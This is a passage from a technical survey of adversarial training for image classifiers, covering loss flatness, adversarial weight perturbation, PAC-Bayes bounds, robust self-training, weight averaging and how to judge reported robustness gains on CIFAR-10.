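The table shows eight of the 19 methods that Stutz and colleagues list, all trained on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Their error rates are converted here to robust accuracy. Entropy-SGD is an optimiser designed to find wide valleys in the loss, label smoothing gives each wrong class a small share of the label, and SiLU is a smooth replacement for ReLU.

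| Training | Robust, training set | Robust, test, end | Robust, test, early stopping | Average-case rise | Worst-case rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AT | 89.3% | 37.2% | 45.4% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| AWP | 56.9% | 45.7% | 46.4% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| TRADES | 84.2% | 43.3% | 46.6% | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| AutoAugment | 52.1% | 46.0% | 46.5% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Entropy-SGD | 53.9% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
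| Label smoothing | 92.0% | 38.8% | 46.0% | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| SiLU | 94.4% | 40.0% | 46.3% | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| AT with unlabelled pictures | 56.8% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 0.32 | 1.20 |

AWP makes the loss landscape much flatter than plain adversarial training does by both measures. This settles a doubt raised by the plots, where the landscape under AWP looked very sharp along harmful directions. The worst-case measure covers only very small changes to the weights, so the landscape could still be steep for larger ones.

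Across all the networks Stutz and colleagues trained, robust loss had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case flatness and 0.54 with worst-case flatness. The lower worst-case correlation somewhat weakens the case that flatness explains AWP's gain, because AWP flattens the loss in the worst direction. Stutz and colleagues caution that the worst-case number depends heavily on the choice of $\xi$ and is less comparable between methods.

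The correlation of 0.85 overstates how well flatness predicts accuracy, because robust loss also depends on the network's confidence. Suppose an attack on a two-class network puts the wrong class ahead by 3 points of score. The loss is 3.05, and a weight shift that widens the lead by 10% raises it by 0.29. If all the network's scores were twice as large, the loss would be 6.00, and widening the lead by 10% would raise it by 0.60. The loss and its steepness would both roughly double, but the network would misclassify the same pictures. The table shows this effect for label smoothing, which nearly halves the average-case rise but adds only 1.6 points to robust accuracy at the end of training.

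Ranking the 19 methods by robust accuracy instead of robust loss gives a correlation with flatness of about 0.7 for both the average-case and worst-case measures. Flatness still predicts robustness, but the correlation is weaker than the headline figure, and the average-case measure no longer has an advantage.

Flatness mainly predicts robust overfitting. Stutz and colleagues sorted the methods into three groups by robust accuracy at the end of training, and the more robust groups were flatter on average. This order does not hold with early stopping, where the mean accuracies of the good, middling and poor groups were 46.4%, 44.0% and 45.6%. Entropy-SGD had the flattest average-case landscape at the end of training, yet plain adversarial training with early stopping was more robust than Entropy-SGD with or without early stopping. Early stopping also picks a flatter point within a single run,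 which fits the flatness account but does not explain why one method's best checkpoint is more robust than another's.

In Stutz and colleagues' experiment, AWP's best checkpoint is only one point ahead of plain adversarial training. They tested on 1,000 images, so each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, and this experiment alone could not have established the gain.

With AWP, the gap between training and test accuracy shrank from 52.1 points to 11.2, as test accuracy rose by 8.5 points and training accuracy fell by 32.4. Stutz and colleagues suggest that several methods work this way, by keeping the network from fitting its training images too closely. But the amount of fitting cannot be the whole explanation, because Entropy-SGD and AutoAugment held training accuracy down to similar levels, yet AutoAugment was 4.6 points more robust on the test set.

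### Flatness in ordinary training

If flatness causes good generalisation, it should also do so without attacks, where researchers have studied it for much longer. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested this on unmodified data with image and language models. They limited how far each weight could shift in proportion to the weight's size, which removes the rescaling problem. They also repeated the measurement with every network's scores brought to a common scale, to remove the effect of confidence. To find the worst shift, they applied one of AutoAttack's self-adjusting attacks to weights instead of images.

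Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Sharpness mostly correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, which can help or hurt generalisation depending on the task. In several experiments, sharper networks did better on data unlike the training set. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that the right measure of sharpness depends on the data in ways that are poorly understood.

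Older results were more favourable. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) cites a study of more than 10,000 networks in which measures combining sharpness with weight size had rank correlations of 0.360 and 0.398 with generalisation. A correlation of 0.398 means the measure ordered about 70% of pairs of networks correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

None of these networks faced an attack, so the results do not contradict the link that Stutz and colleagues found for robust loss. But they make it risky to assume that flatter networks generalise better simply because they are flatter.

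### The PAC-Bayes argument

Wu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for AWP to work. PAC-Bayes theory bounds the error of a network whose weights have been shifted at random. The bound depends partly on how far the trained weights lie from a "prior", a distribution over weights chosen without looking at the training data. Let $\hat R(\mathbf w)$ be the robust error on the $n$ training pictures, $R(\mathbf w)$ the robust error over all pictures, and $\mathbf u$ a random shift. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

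$$\mathbb E_{\mathbf u}[R(\mathbf w+\mathbf u)]\le \hat R(\mathbf w)+\Big\{\mathbb E_{\mathbf u}[\hat R(\mathbf w+\mathbf u)]-\hat R(\mathbf w)\Big\}+4\sqrt{\frac1n\Big(\mathrm{KL}+\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\Big)}.$$

The bracketed term measures flatness under random shifts of the weights. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shifted weights and the prior. The theory also covers attacks, because it allows any loss between 0 and 1, including one that counts a picture as wrong whenever an attack on it can succeed.

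The argument builds on *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017), where Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues warn that flatness alone does not guarantee generalisation and has to be combined with the size of the weights. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) makes the same point about the bound, where flatness controls one of the two relevant terms and the KL term has to be controlled as well.

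Wu and colleagues deal with the KL term by making it constant. They take both the shift and the prior to be Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every weight, centre the prior on zero, and set $\sigma=\alpha\|\mathbf w\|$. For two Gaussians of equal variance, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by $2\sigma^2$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{\|\mathbf w\|^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac1{2\alpha^2}.$$

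(The paper prints $1/(2\alpha)$, which must be a misprint.) The size of the weights cancels out, and the paper concludes that flatness bounds the robust generalisation gap.

But a constant can still be enormous, and the paper doesn't calculate this one. A PreAct ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. A random shift with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ weights has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt d$. For this to be a fraction $\gamma$ of the weight vector's length, $\alpha$ has to be $\gamma/\sqrt d$. The KL term is then $d/(2\gamma^2)$, and with 50,000 training images the last term of the bound is roughly $42/\gamma$.

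| Length of the shift, as a multiple of the weights | $\alpha$ | Last term of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0000015 | 8,400 |
| 1 | 0.0003 | 42 |
| 42 | 0.013 | 1 |

At AWP's usual shift size, the theorem therefore bounds the robust error at about 8,400, though an error cannot exceed 1. Even with the misprinted formula, the last term would be about 10. For the correct formula's last term to fall to 1, the random shift would have to be 42 times as long as the weights, which would erase everything the network had learned.

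The argument still fails if we take $\alpha=0.005$ directly. The last term would be 2.5, still above 1, and the random shifts would be 17 times as long as the weights. AWP's worst case covers only shifts up to 0.005 times the weights' length, so it would no longer bound the average in the brackets.

The bound also does not distinguish AWP from plain adversarial training. Its last term is the same for both networks. Its bracketed term averages over random weight shifts, which at $\gamma=0.005$ have no visible effect on the loss of a network from plain adversarial training. AWP minimises a worst case that is always at least as large as this average, but the average was already close to zero without AWP, while the gap that the bound is supposed to limit was around 40 points.

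Loose bounds are common in this area, and a bound that is far too large can still rank networks correctly. However, *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which the bounds of Neyshabur and colleagues grew with the training set, although more data normally improves generalisation. This is a reason to doubt even the ranking. Tsai and colleagues obtained bounds below 1 for networks whose weights an attacker shifts, but those bounds do not carry over to attacked images.

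The argument still suggests that flatness should be measured relative to the size of the weights and considered together with it. AWP also makes the weights in the deeper layers smaller than plain adversarial training does. The argument leaves room for better choices of random shift, since the shifts need not be equally large or independent across weights. *S2O* (2026) includes the correlations between weights in the bound, uses them during training, and reports higher robustness than plain adversarial training.

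### Examples, labels and features

Other explanations start from what the network learns instead of the shape of its loss. AWP bases its weight perturbation on the average loss over the whole batch, whereas *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* perturbs the weights only for attacked pictures whose loss is already low. The paper reports that these are the pictures that matter for preventing robust overfitting, and that perturbing for high-loss pictures is unnecessary and can harm robustness.

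The network already fits low-loss pictures well, so further training on them is likely to lead to memorisation. If that memorisation causes robust overfitting, AWP may help mainly by keeping the loss on these pictures from falling further. A variant that perturbs the weights only for these pictures would then do as well as AWP or better, even if it left the overall loss landscape steeper. Comparing the flatness of the two methods at equal robust accuracy would help decide between this explanation and the one based on flatness.

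Wei and colleagues mention label noise as a further explanation. An attack can change a picture so much that its original label no longer describes it well, as with the horse that people stopped recognising. Adversarial training keeps the old label anyway, so a network that eventually fits every such label learns some wrong answers. If this explanation is right, softer labels should help, and Wei and colleagues cite a rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48% when another network supplies them. Their own explanation, that the network stops using features that classes share, also predicts this improvement, so the result doesn't favour either one.

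Stutz and colleagues compared label smoothing with random label noise, which gives the network the same labels on average. At the end of training, the network trained with noise was flatter (an average-case rise of 0.33 compared with 0.65) and more robust (43.8% compared with 38.8%). The average label therefore cannot explain everything, and the difference is in the direction that the flatness account predicts. At the best checkpoints, however, label smoothing was more robust (46.0% compared with 44.5%).

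Sharpness-aware minimisation flattens the loss without attacking any pictures, but it improves robustness far less than adversarial training does. This isn't evidence against the flatness account of AWP, which concerns the loss on attacked pictures. Stutz and colleagues also don't expect flatness of the loss on unattacked pictures to accompany robustness.

### When a flat direction destroys robustness

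Training against a one-step attack takes little compute but can fail suddenly. Partway through a run, accuracy under PGD drops almost to zero while the network still resists the one-step attack used in training. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, is much faster and more severe than robust overfitting.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a ResNet-18's weights every 100 updates. In the 100 updates around the collapse, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while standard accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. He also kept a running average of the weights, and the averaged network's robust accuracy stayed at 44–46% throughout.

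He then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the one-step attack at each point. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along the way, but 69–77% of the robust accuracy disappeared. In this direction, the training loss is nearly flat while robustness to PGD falls steeply. The gradient of the training loss along the line is almost zero, so training does little to reverse the drift.

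Flatness therefore means little unless it is measured with a strong enough attack. Wu and colleagues showed that keeping the attack fixed while the weights change gives a misleading landscape, and Pan's measurements show that even a recomputed attack can mislead if it takes only one step. AWP searches for weight shifts that raise the training loss, so it may miss the dangerous direction when that loss comes from a one-step attack.

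Weight perturbation may nevertheless help here. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, a December 2025 thesis by Runqi Lin, attributes catastrophic overfitting to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", ways of resisting the one-step attack without becoming robust. It proposes disrupting these shortcuts by perturbing the weights by amounts adapted to each layer. Both accounts can be true if the perturbation stops the shortcut from forming before the network reaches the flat direction. Pan's comparison of 21 published methods and his own omits layer-wise perturbation, so it does not settle the question.

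Pan's own remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. It does not target the loss landscape. The reset has to happen at the right time. In one run with the 8-point threshold, final accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.6%. With a 10-point threshold, the reset came one epoch later, after the average had started to drift, and final accuracy was 7.9%.

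The reset also needs a training method that keeps the average robust. Plain one-step training does not, so Pan added two penalties on the difference between the network's outputs for original and attacked pictures. On CIFAR-10, this method collapsed in two of four runs without the reset and in none of four with it. With the reset, mean accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.5%, the same as for PGD training with weight averaging, which took about twice as long. With so few runs, Pan calculates that the true rate of collapse could still be as high as 53%.

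## Using both together

A single training run can use both extra pictures and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* combines AWP with robust self-training (RST) in this way:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled pictures and use it to give the extra pictures pseudo-labels.
2. Draw a batch that mixes labelled and pseudo-labelled pictures. Attack every picture in it at the current weights, looking for the change that most alters the network's predictions.
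3. Compute AWP's weight shift from the TRADES loss on the whole batch.
4. Update the original weights with the gradient at the shifted ones.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat for every batch. All the pictures in a batch share one weight shift, so those with wrong pseudo-labels also influence its direction. This may be a weakness, because *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* found that perturbing the weights for high-loss pictures can harm robustness, and a wrongly labelled picture often has a high loss.

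### How much the gains overlap

The table gives results on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack. RST uses the 500,000 pictures from Tiny Images, and AWP's $\gamma$ is 0.005.

| Training | Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 84.65% | 53.08% | 31.6 |
| TRADES with AWP | WRN-34-10 | 85.36% | 56.17% | 29.2 |
| RST | WRN-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 30.2 |
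| RST with AWP | WRN-28-10 | 88.25% | 60.05% | 28.2 |

AWP adds 3.1 points of robust accuracy without extra images but only 0.5 with them. The extra images add 6.5 points without AWP and 3.9 with it. If the two gains added up, the combination would reach 62.6%, which is 2.6 points above its actual robust accuracy.

The difference in size between the networks probably matters little. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained both designs under the same conditions. The larger one was 0.4 points more robust without extra images and 0.1 points more robust with them.

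AWP also helped a WRN-28-10 pretrained on ImageNet, raising its robust accuracy from 54.9% to 57.4% and its standard accuracy from 87.9% to 88.3%. So neither the smaller network nor the use of outside data is enough to explain why AWP adds so little to RST. A more likely reason is that the pretrained network is trained for its last 50 epochs on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which it can start to memorise. In RST, the extra images stay in the training set to the end. Carmon and colleagues found that they already prevent robust overfitting, which leaves less for AWP to correct.

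The 0.5-point gain is also uncertain. The RST row appears to describe the network that Carmon and colleagues released, since Gowal and colleagues list that network with the same two accuracies. If so, the comparison is between networks trained by two different groups. When Gowal and colleagues trained one network ten times with extra pictures, its robust accuracy varied by about 0.25 points, so a half-point difference between two single runs could be chance. But AWP adds 1.1 points to RST under both 20-step PGD and SPSA, so there is probably some real gain.

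### Why the accuracy gap barely moves

Extra pictures raise robust accuracy by 6.5 points but narrow the gap between standard and robust accuracy by only 1.4, because standard accuracy also rises by 5.0 points. As in the original RST experiments, the pictures help the network recognise objects as well as keep its predictions stable.

The gap also understates the improvement in stability. A picture counts as robust only if the network also classifies it correctly before the attack, so a network that classifies more pictures correctly can lose more of them under attack. The TRADES network still classifies 62.7% of these pictures correctly under attack. If RST had kept the same share, its gap would have widened to 33.5 points, but it keeps 66.4%, so its gap is 30.2 points.

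AWP narrows the gap between standard and robust accuracy by 2.4 points for TRADES and 2.0 for RST. Both accuracies rise with TRADES, but 1.4 of the 2.0 points for RST come from lower standard accuracy. RST with AWP has the smallest gap of the four methods, but it is not clearly better than RST alone, because it makes fewer mistakes only when more than about 73% of inputs are attacked.

### Other choices that decide the result

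Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 networks to find out which details of adversarial training matter. They started from plain adversarial training of a WRN-28-10 and mostly changed one thing at a time, with and without the 500,000 extra images. The table shows how many points each change added to robust accuracy under a combination of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted.

| Change | No extra pictures | 500,000 extra pictures |
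|---|---|---|
| None (robust accuracy) | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| TRADES loss | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| Weight averaging | +1.30 | +0.73 |
| Swish in place of ReLU | +0.60 | +1.13 |
| 30% labelled pictures per batch instead of 50% | – | +0.95 |
| WRN-34-20 | +2.11 | +2.49 |
| WRN-46-20 | +2.44 | +2.73 |

Each variant's result comes from the better of two training runs, chosen by performance on held-out images, while the baseline's result is an average of ten runs. This slightly favours the variants, so a gain of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence of a real improvement.

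Increasing network size helps at least as much with extra pictures as without them. Adding depth used computation more effectively than adding width. A WRN-46-15 and a WRN-28-20 both took about five hours to train, but the deeper WRN-46-15 was more robust by 1.0 points without extra pictures and 0.7 points with them.

The share of unlabelled pictures in each batch strongly affects robust accuracy. At a 10% share, accuracy was 51.8%, barely above training without them. It rose to 58.4% at 50% and 59.4% at 70%, then fell to 58.1% at 90%. Moving from 50% to 70% raises each unlabelled picture's weight from a tenth of a labelled one's to nearly a quarter. The best share was also 70% for a set of a million pictures, so the balance between the two sources seems to matter more than the weight of a single picture.

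Swish is another name for SiLU. Two other smooth functions, ELU and softplus, gave lower robust accuracy than ReLU in both settings, so smoothness alone does not explain Swish's advantage.

The choice of pictures also mattered. Gowal and colleagues picked 500,000 from Tiny Images with a different classifier and got 59.1% robust accuracy, compared with 58.4% using the set from Carmon and colleagues. They got 57.3% with 200,000 pictures and 58.9% with a million. Their gain of 1.8 points between 200,000 and 500,000 pictures contrasts with the results of Uesato and colleagues, whose robust accuracy fell over the same range. Gowal and colleagues used much the same loss as UAT-FT, which strengthens the case that the earlier drop came from the pictures or the network.

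They then combined TRADES, weight averaging, Swish and the 70% share. A WRN-28-10 trained this way reached 62.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 89.5% standard accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 3.3 points higher than that of RST on the same design, and 2.7 points higher than that of RST with AWP. A WRN-70-16 reached 65.9% robust and 91.1% standard accuracy. For the smaller network, the full recipe gained 4.4 points over the baseline, close to the 4.6-point sum of the separate gains, including the one from the new pictures. The gains from these changes therefore almost add up, unlike those from extra pictures and AWP.

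### Weight averaging compared with AWP

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, $\bar{\mathbf w}$, and moves it slightly towards the current weights after every update:

$$\bar{\mathbf w}\leftarrow\tau\bar{\mathbf w}+(1-\tau)\mathbf w.$$

The usual setting is $\tau=0.995$, as *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022) notes. The average then covers roughly the last 200 updates. Training continues from $\mathbf w$ as before, and only the finished classifier uses $\bar{\mathbf w}$. The method needs memory for a second copy of the weights but no additional passes through the network.

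*Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proposed averaging the weights from a single training run as a substitute for an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined. Training several robust networks takes a lot of computation, and it is unclear what the attack should target during training. Attacks on individual members are not the strongest attacks on the ensemble, but training against attacks on the whole ensemble leaves its members weaker. Weight averaging avoids both problems because it trains only one network.

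The valley from the AWP explanation also shows how averaging can help. Suppose the curvature across the valley is 400 and the updates alternate between $b=0.05$ and $b=-0.05$. The loss is 0.5 at both points, but their average lies on the valley floor, where the loss is zero. Averaging moves the network towards the middle of the valley, whereas AWP pushes it to a wider part. The effects may be more alike in real networks. Gowal and colleagues cite Tianlong Chen and colleagues, who also attribute the benefit of averaging to a flatter loss landscape.

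Gowal and colleagues found that averaging also made it easier to choose a checkpoint. Robust accuracy was higher with averaging and stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, whereas without averaging it peaked only briefly after the second cut in the learning rate.

Which method helps more depends on the training loss. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) reports the effect of averaging on a WRN-34-10 without extra images, the same design that Wu and colleagues used for AWP. The table shows the change in robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

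| Training loss | Weight averaging | AWP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | +2.63 | +1.44 |
| TRADES | +1.15 | +3.09 |
| MART | −2.01 | +3.13 |

The two groups trained their networks differently, so small differences between the columns mean little. But the pattern is clear enough to suggest using averaging with plain adversarial training and AWP with TRADES. With MART, averaging also lowered standard accuracy by 6.3 points.

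Like AWP, weight averaging needs a well-chosen setting, and it can lower robust accuracy when it includes weights from too early in training. At $\tau=0.999$, which covers about 1,000 updates, it still raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points without extra pictures but lowered it by 1.3 points with them. The run with extra pictures had only 19,500 updates, compared with 78,000 without, so the average included weights from a much earlier stage of training.

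Both methods also help less when there are extra pictures. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) proposes the opposite for averaging, that it works better when robust overfitting is reduced. This is plausible, because during overfitting the newest weights are worse than the older ones and make the average worse. But Gowal and colleagues' figures do not fit this proposal, since averaging added 1.3 points without extra pictures and 0.7 with them. Perhaps extra pictures improve the average but leave fewer mistakes for it to correct.

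Recent training recipes that use generated pictures keep weight averaging but leave out AWP. For their Wide ResNets, Huang and colleagues copied the training setup of Wang and colleagues, with TRADES, ten-step PGD and averaging at $\tau=0.995$. They mention AWP only as an earlier remedy for robust overfitting. They do not explain the omission directly, but they remark that methods aimed at overfitting tend to lower standard accuracy when the training set includes generated pictures. One of their examples is IKL, a revised form of the KL penalty, which raised robust accuracy from 67.3% to 67.8% with 20 million generated pictures but lowered standard accuracy from 92.4% to 92.2%. AWP had a similar effect on RST, with a larger loss of standard accuracy. With so many pictures, little robust overfitting is left for AWP to correct, so its extra computation is hard to justify. Averaging adds almost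 no computation, so it is worth keeping even for a small gain.

These results don't rule out a benefit from AWP on top of averaging. Gowal and colleagues thought adding AWP to their recipe might improve robustness further, but suspected that averaging already had much the same effect.

### Perturbing weights without any labels

Unlabelled pictures and weight perturbation can also work together before the network sees any labels. Zhang, Tang and Cao (2024), in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Training via Diverse Augmented Queries and Self-Supervised Double Perturbation*, start with a network $f_1$ that has learned features from unlabelled pictures without attacks. They freeze it and train a second network $f_2$ to maximise

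$$\cos\big(f_2(x),f_1(x)\big)+\lambda\cos\big(f_2(x'),f_2(x)\big),$$

where $x'$ is the attacked picture and $\cos$ measures the similarity of two sets of features. The frozen features take the place of fixed pseudo-labels, and the second term keeps the new network's features stable under attack. As in UAT++, training uses both a fixed target and the network's own current output. Labels come in only afterwards, to fine-tune the network as a classifier.

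Double perturbation changes both the pictures and the weights. The attack on a picture pushes its features away from the frozen ones, and the weight shift lowers the similarities in the formula as much as possible. The weight shift starts only late in training, because learning robust features without labels is already hard and an early shift would make it harder.

Without these changes, a ResNet-34 pretrained on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned overfitted substantially: under attack, it correctly classified 75.6% of training images but only 56.6% of test images. The full method raised accuracy under AutoAttack by more than one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and more than two on CIFAR-100, and raised standard accuracy by more than two on both. But it also uses much stronger distortions of the training images, with separate normalisation layers for each kind, so these gains cannot be attributed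 to the weight perturbation alone.

### Choosing a combination

The amount of training data is the best guide to whether AWP is worth using.

| Training data | Where to start | Use of AWP |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of labelled pictures | TRADES with early stopping | Worth using from the start |
| The same, with a network pretrained on other data | Fine-tuning with adversarial training | Worth using, with a small $\gamma$ |
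| Several hundred thousand relevant unlabelled pictures as well | RST with about 70% unlabelled pictures per batch and weight averaging | Try last |
| A million or more generated pictures | TRADES with weight averaging and longer training | Leave out at first |

When computation is limited, extra images usually improve robustness most for the computation they use. In Gowal and colleagues' setup, they raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by 7.6 points and lengthened its training from an hour and a half to two hours. Moving to a WRN-46-15 added about two points but took five hours. Settings that need little extra computation, such as weight averaging, the Swish activation and the share of unlabelled images, are therefore worth adjusting before trying a larger network.

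Strengthening the training attack is a poor use of further computation. Going from ten steps to 16 takes about 55% more passes through the network and added only half a point of robust accuracy. Using four steps takes less than half the computation of ten, but robust accuracy was 2.9 points lower, both with and without extra pictures.

Longer training helps only if there is enough data. Without extra images, training for 400 epochs instead of 200 lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 points. With 500,000 extra images, it fell by 1.4 points between 400 and 800 epochs, even with early stopping. With 20 million generated images, a WRN-28-10 can train for 2,400 epochs and reach 67.3%. This takes about 80 hours at the two minutes per epoch that Huang and colleagues report for CIFAR training on four H100 processors. Their ViT-B/2 reached 66.4% on the same images after 500 epochs, or about 17 hours at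 that rate, so changing the architecture can save more time than training the old one for fewer epochs.

AWP requires more care with small networks. It lowered the PreAct ResNet-18's standard accuracy by 3.6 points. If a network already fits its attacked training pictures poorly, using a larger network is likely to help more than AWP, because AWP makes the pictures even harder to fit.

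## Judging a reported gain

Many reported gains in robust accuracy from these methods are between 0.5 and 3 percentage points. A weak attack, a poorly trained baseline or a lucky checkpoint can each produce a difference of that size. Readers can often detect these problems from a paper's tables. The attack is the first thing to check, because the other checks mean little if the robust accuracies are wrong.

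### The attack

In the experiments of Uesato and colleagues with 200,000 extra pictures, UAT++ led TRADES by 5.07 points under a 20-step attack but by only 0.77 under MultiTargeted. The stronger attack lowered the accuracy of TRADES by 4.5 points and that of UAT++ by 8.8. With 500,000 extra pictures, UAT++ was 0.9 points ahead of TRADES under the 20-step attack and 3.6 behind under MultiTargeted. The 20-step attack was too weak. Gradient masking was not the cause, since the gradient-free SPSA attack did no better than PGD.

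The gain from robust self-training held up better. Carmon and colleagues measured a lead over TRADES of 7.1 points with their own PGD attack, and the lead is about 6.5 points under AutoAttack. They had tuned their attack against their own network, and raising the number of random restarts from 2 to 20 lowered the network's accuracy only from 62.7% to 62.3%. AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, lowered it to 59.5%, so running different attacks is a better test than running one attack for longer.

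A weak attack can also hide a gain. When Carmon and colleagues ran an older attack by Carlini and Wagner on 1,000 test images, robust self-training scored 64.9% and TRADES 65.0%. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports that adding AWP to robust self-training lowers accuracy by 1.7 points under a one-step attack but raises it by 1.1 points under 20-step PGD.

### The baseline

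When Carmon and colleagues first trained TRADES without extra images, using their own settings, they got 50.8% robust accuracy. Switching to the published TRADES settings helped somewhat. They then saw that robust accuracy fell late in training, and stopping early raised the result to 54.1%. Another comparison in the same paper gives 47.5% for what seem to be the original settings. With unlabelled images the robust accuracy was 62.5%, so the apparent gain ranges from 8.4 to 15 percentage points, depending on which baseline is used.

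| Baseline without extra pictures | Robust accuracy | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Own settings, second comparison | 47.5% | 15.0 |
| Own settings, first attempt | 50.8% | 11.7 |
| Published settings with early stopping | 54.1% | 8.4 |
| Published TRADES network | 55.4% | 7.1 |

Carmon and colleagues based their main claim on the last row, which shows the smallest gain and compares their network with a slightly larger one. Gowal and colleagues later trained both versions in a single setup and found a gain of 7.6 points. The true gain is therefore probably seven or eight points, about half the gain over the weakest baseline.

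Published baselines can also be too weak. Uesato and colleagues retrained plain adversarial training with a slightly more efficient attack and a different network design, and reached 52.9% under the 20-step attack, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Comparing a new method only with the older network could have wrongly credited the method with those 5.9 points. Readers can look up what other papers report for the same baseline and a similar network. If those figures are several points higher, the new method's lead may come mostly from tuning.

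### The checkpoint

The AWP results use the checkpoint that did best on the test set, chosen separately for each attack. One row can therefore combine results from several networks, and perhaps no single network achieves them all.

The highest of several measurements also tends to be too high. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally robust and each measurement has an independent random error of about 0.3 points. On average, the highest measurement will be 0.46 points above the true value, compared with 0.17 points for two checkpoints. Real checkpoints are tested on the same images, so their errors are partly the same and the bias is smaller. The bias may still differ between the two methods, because plain adversarial training peaks briefly, while AWP stays near its peak for many epochs and so has more chances to produce a measurement that is too high by chance.

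Rice and colleagues found a difference of 0.2 points between choosing a checkpoint on the test set and choosing it on held-out images. A bias of that size would hardly affect AWP's 3.1-point gain with TRADES, but it would be a large part of the 0.5-point gain with robust self-training.

The remedy is to set aside some training pictures, choose the checkpoint by its robust accuracy on those, and run the final attacks on the test set once. A small validation set makes the choice less precise but does not inflate the reported accuracy. With 1,000 pictures, the sampling error is about 1.6 points. Uesato and colleagues set aside 10,000, which reduces the error to 0.5 points but takes away a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set. When a method uses a teacher or a generator, that model should not be trained on the held-back pictures either. Otherwise the generator may produce near-copies of them, and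 the checkpoint that memorised the most could look like the best.

### Size, computation and chance

In their abstract, Uesato and colleagues credit unlabelled data with an improvement of about four points over the previous best network. That figure compares a WRN-106-8 with the much shallower TRADES network. With the same 200,000 extra images, accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack was 53.4% at 34 layers, 55.0% at 70 and 56.3% at 106. About three of the 3.7 points gained over TRADES therefore came with the added depth.

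Matching methods on computation is harder than matching them on size, because training the baseline for more epochs doesn't help if it overfits, as adversarial training on 50,000 images does. A fairer comparison gives each method the same amount of computation, used in the way that suits it best. For the baseline, that might mean a larger network instead of a longer run.

Small gains are the most likely to be due to chance. Wu and colleagues average five runs and omit the standard deviations because they are below 0.40 points. If both figures in a comparison are such averages, the standard error of their difference is at most 0.25 points, and the 0.5-point gain with robust self-training is about two standard errors. But if the baseline is a single released network, as it seems to be, the standard error could be 0.44 points, almost as large as the gain. The 3.1-point gain with TRADES is far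 larger than the standard error in either case.

The choice of test pictures also adds uncertainty. Suppose that, out of 10,000 pictures, one network withstands attack on 525 where a second fails, and the second withstands attack on 475 where the first fails. The first then leads by 50 pictures, or half a percentage point. If the networks were equally robust, chance would typically produce a difference of about $\sqrt{1000}\approx32$ pictures, so a lead of 50 is weak evidence that the first is more robust.

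### Standard accuracy

Papers should report a method's effect on accuracy for unmodified images alongside its robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues put the standard accuracies for their small networks in an appendix, so the main table shows AWP's 2.6-point gain in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but not its 3.6-point loss in standard accuracy. With both figures, a reader can calculate that the AWP network makes fewer mistakes than the one trained without AWP only if an attacker alters more than about 58% of the inputs.

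Averages can also hide differences between classes. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) compared many published CIFAR-10 networks and found that accuracy on deer fell especially sharply under $\ell_\infty$ attack. More robust networks generally had smaller relative differences between classes, but MART's were noticeably larger than those of other methods with similar robust accuracy.

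### What RobustBench compares

RobustBench's maintainers do several of these checks. They run AutoAttack on each submitted network themselves, at fixed attack sizes, which on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$. An entry needs a public paper and a copy of the weights, though the weights can stay private. The maintainers may temporarily list a network without its weights, but they mark the result as unverified.

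They exclude three kinds of classifier that can defeat standard attacks without being robust:

- classifiers whose output has zero gradient with respect to the input, for example because they round it;
- classifiers with random components;
- classifiers that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify a picture.

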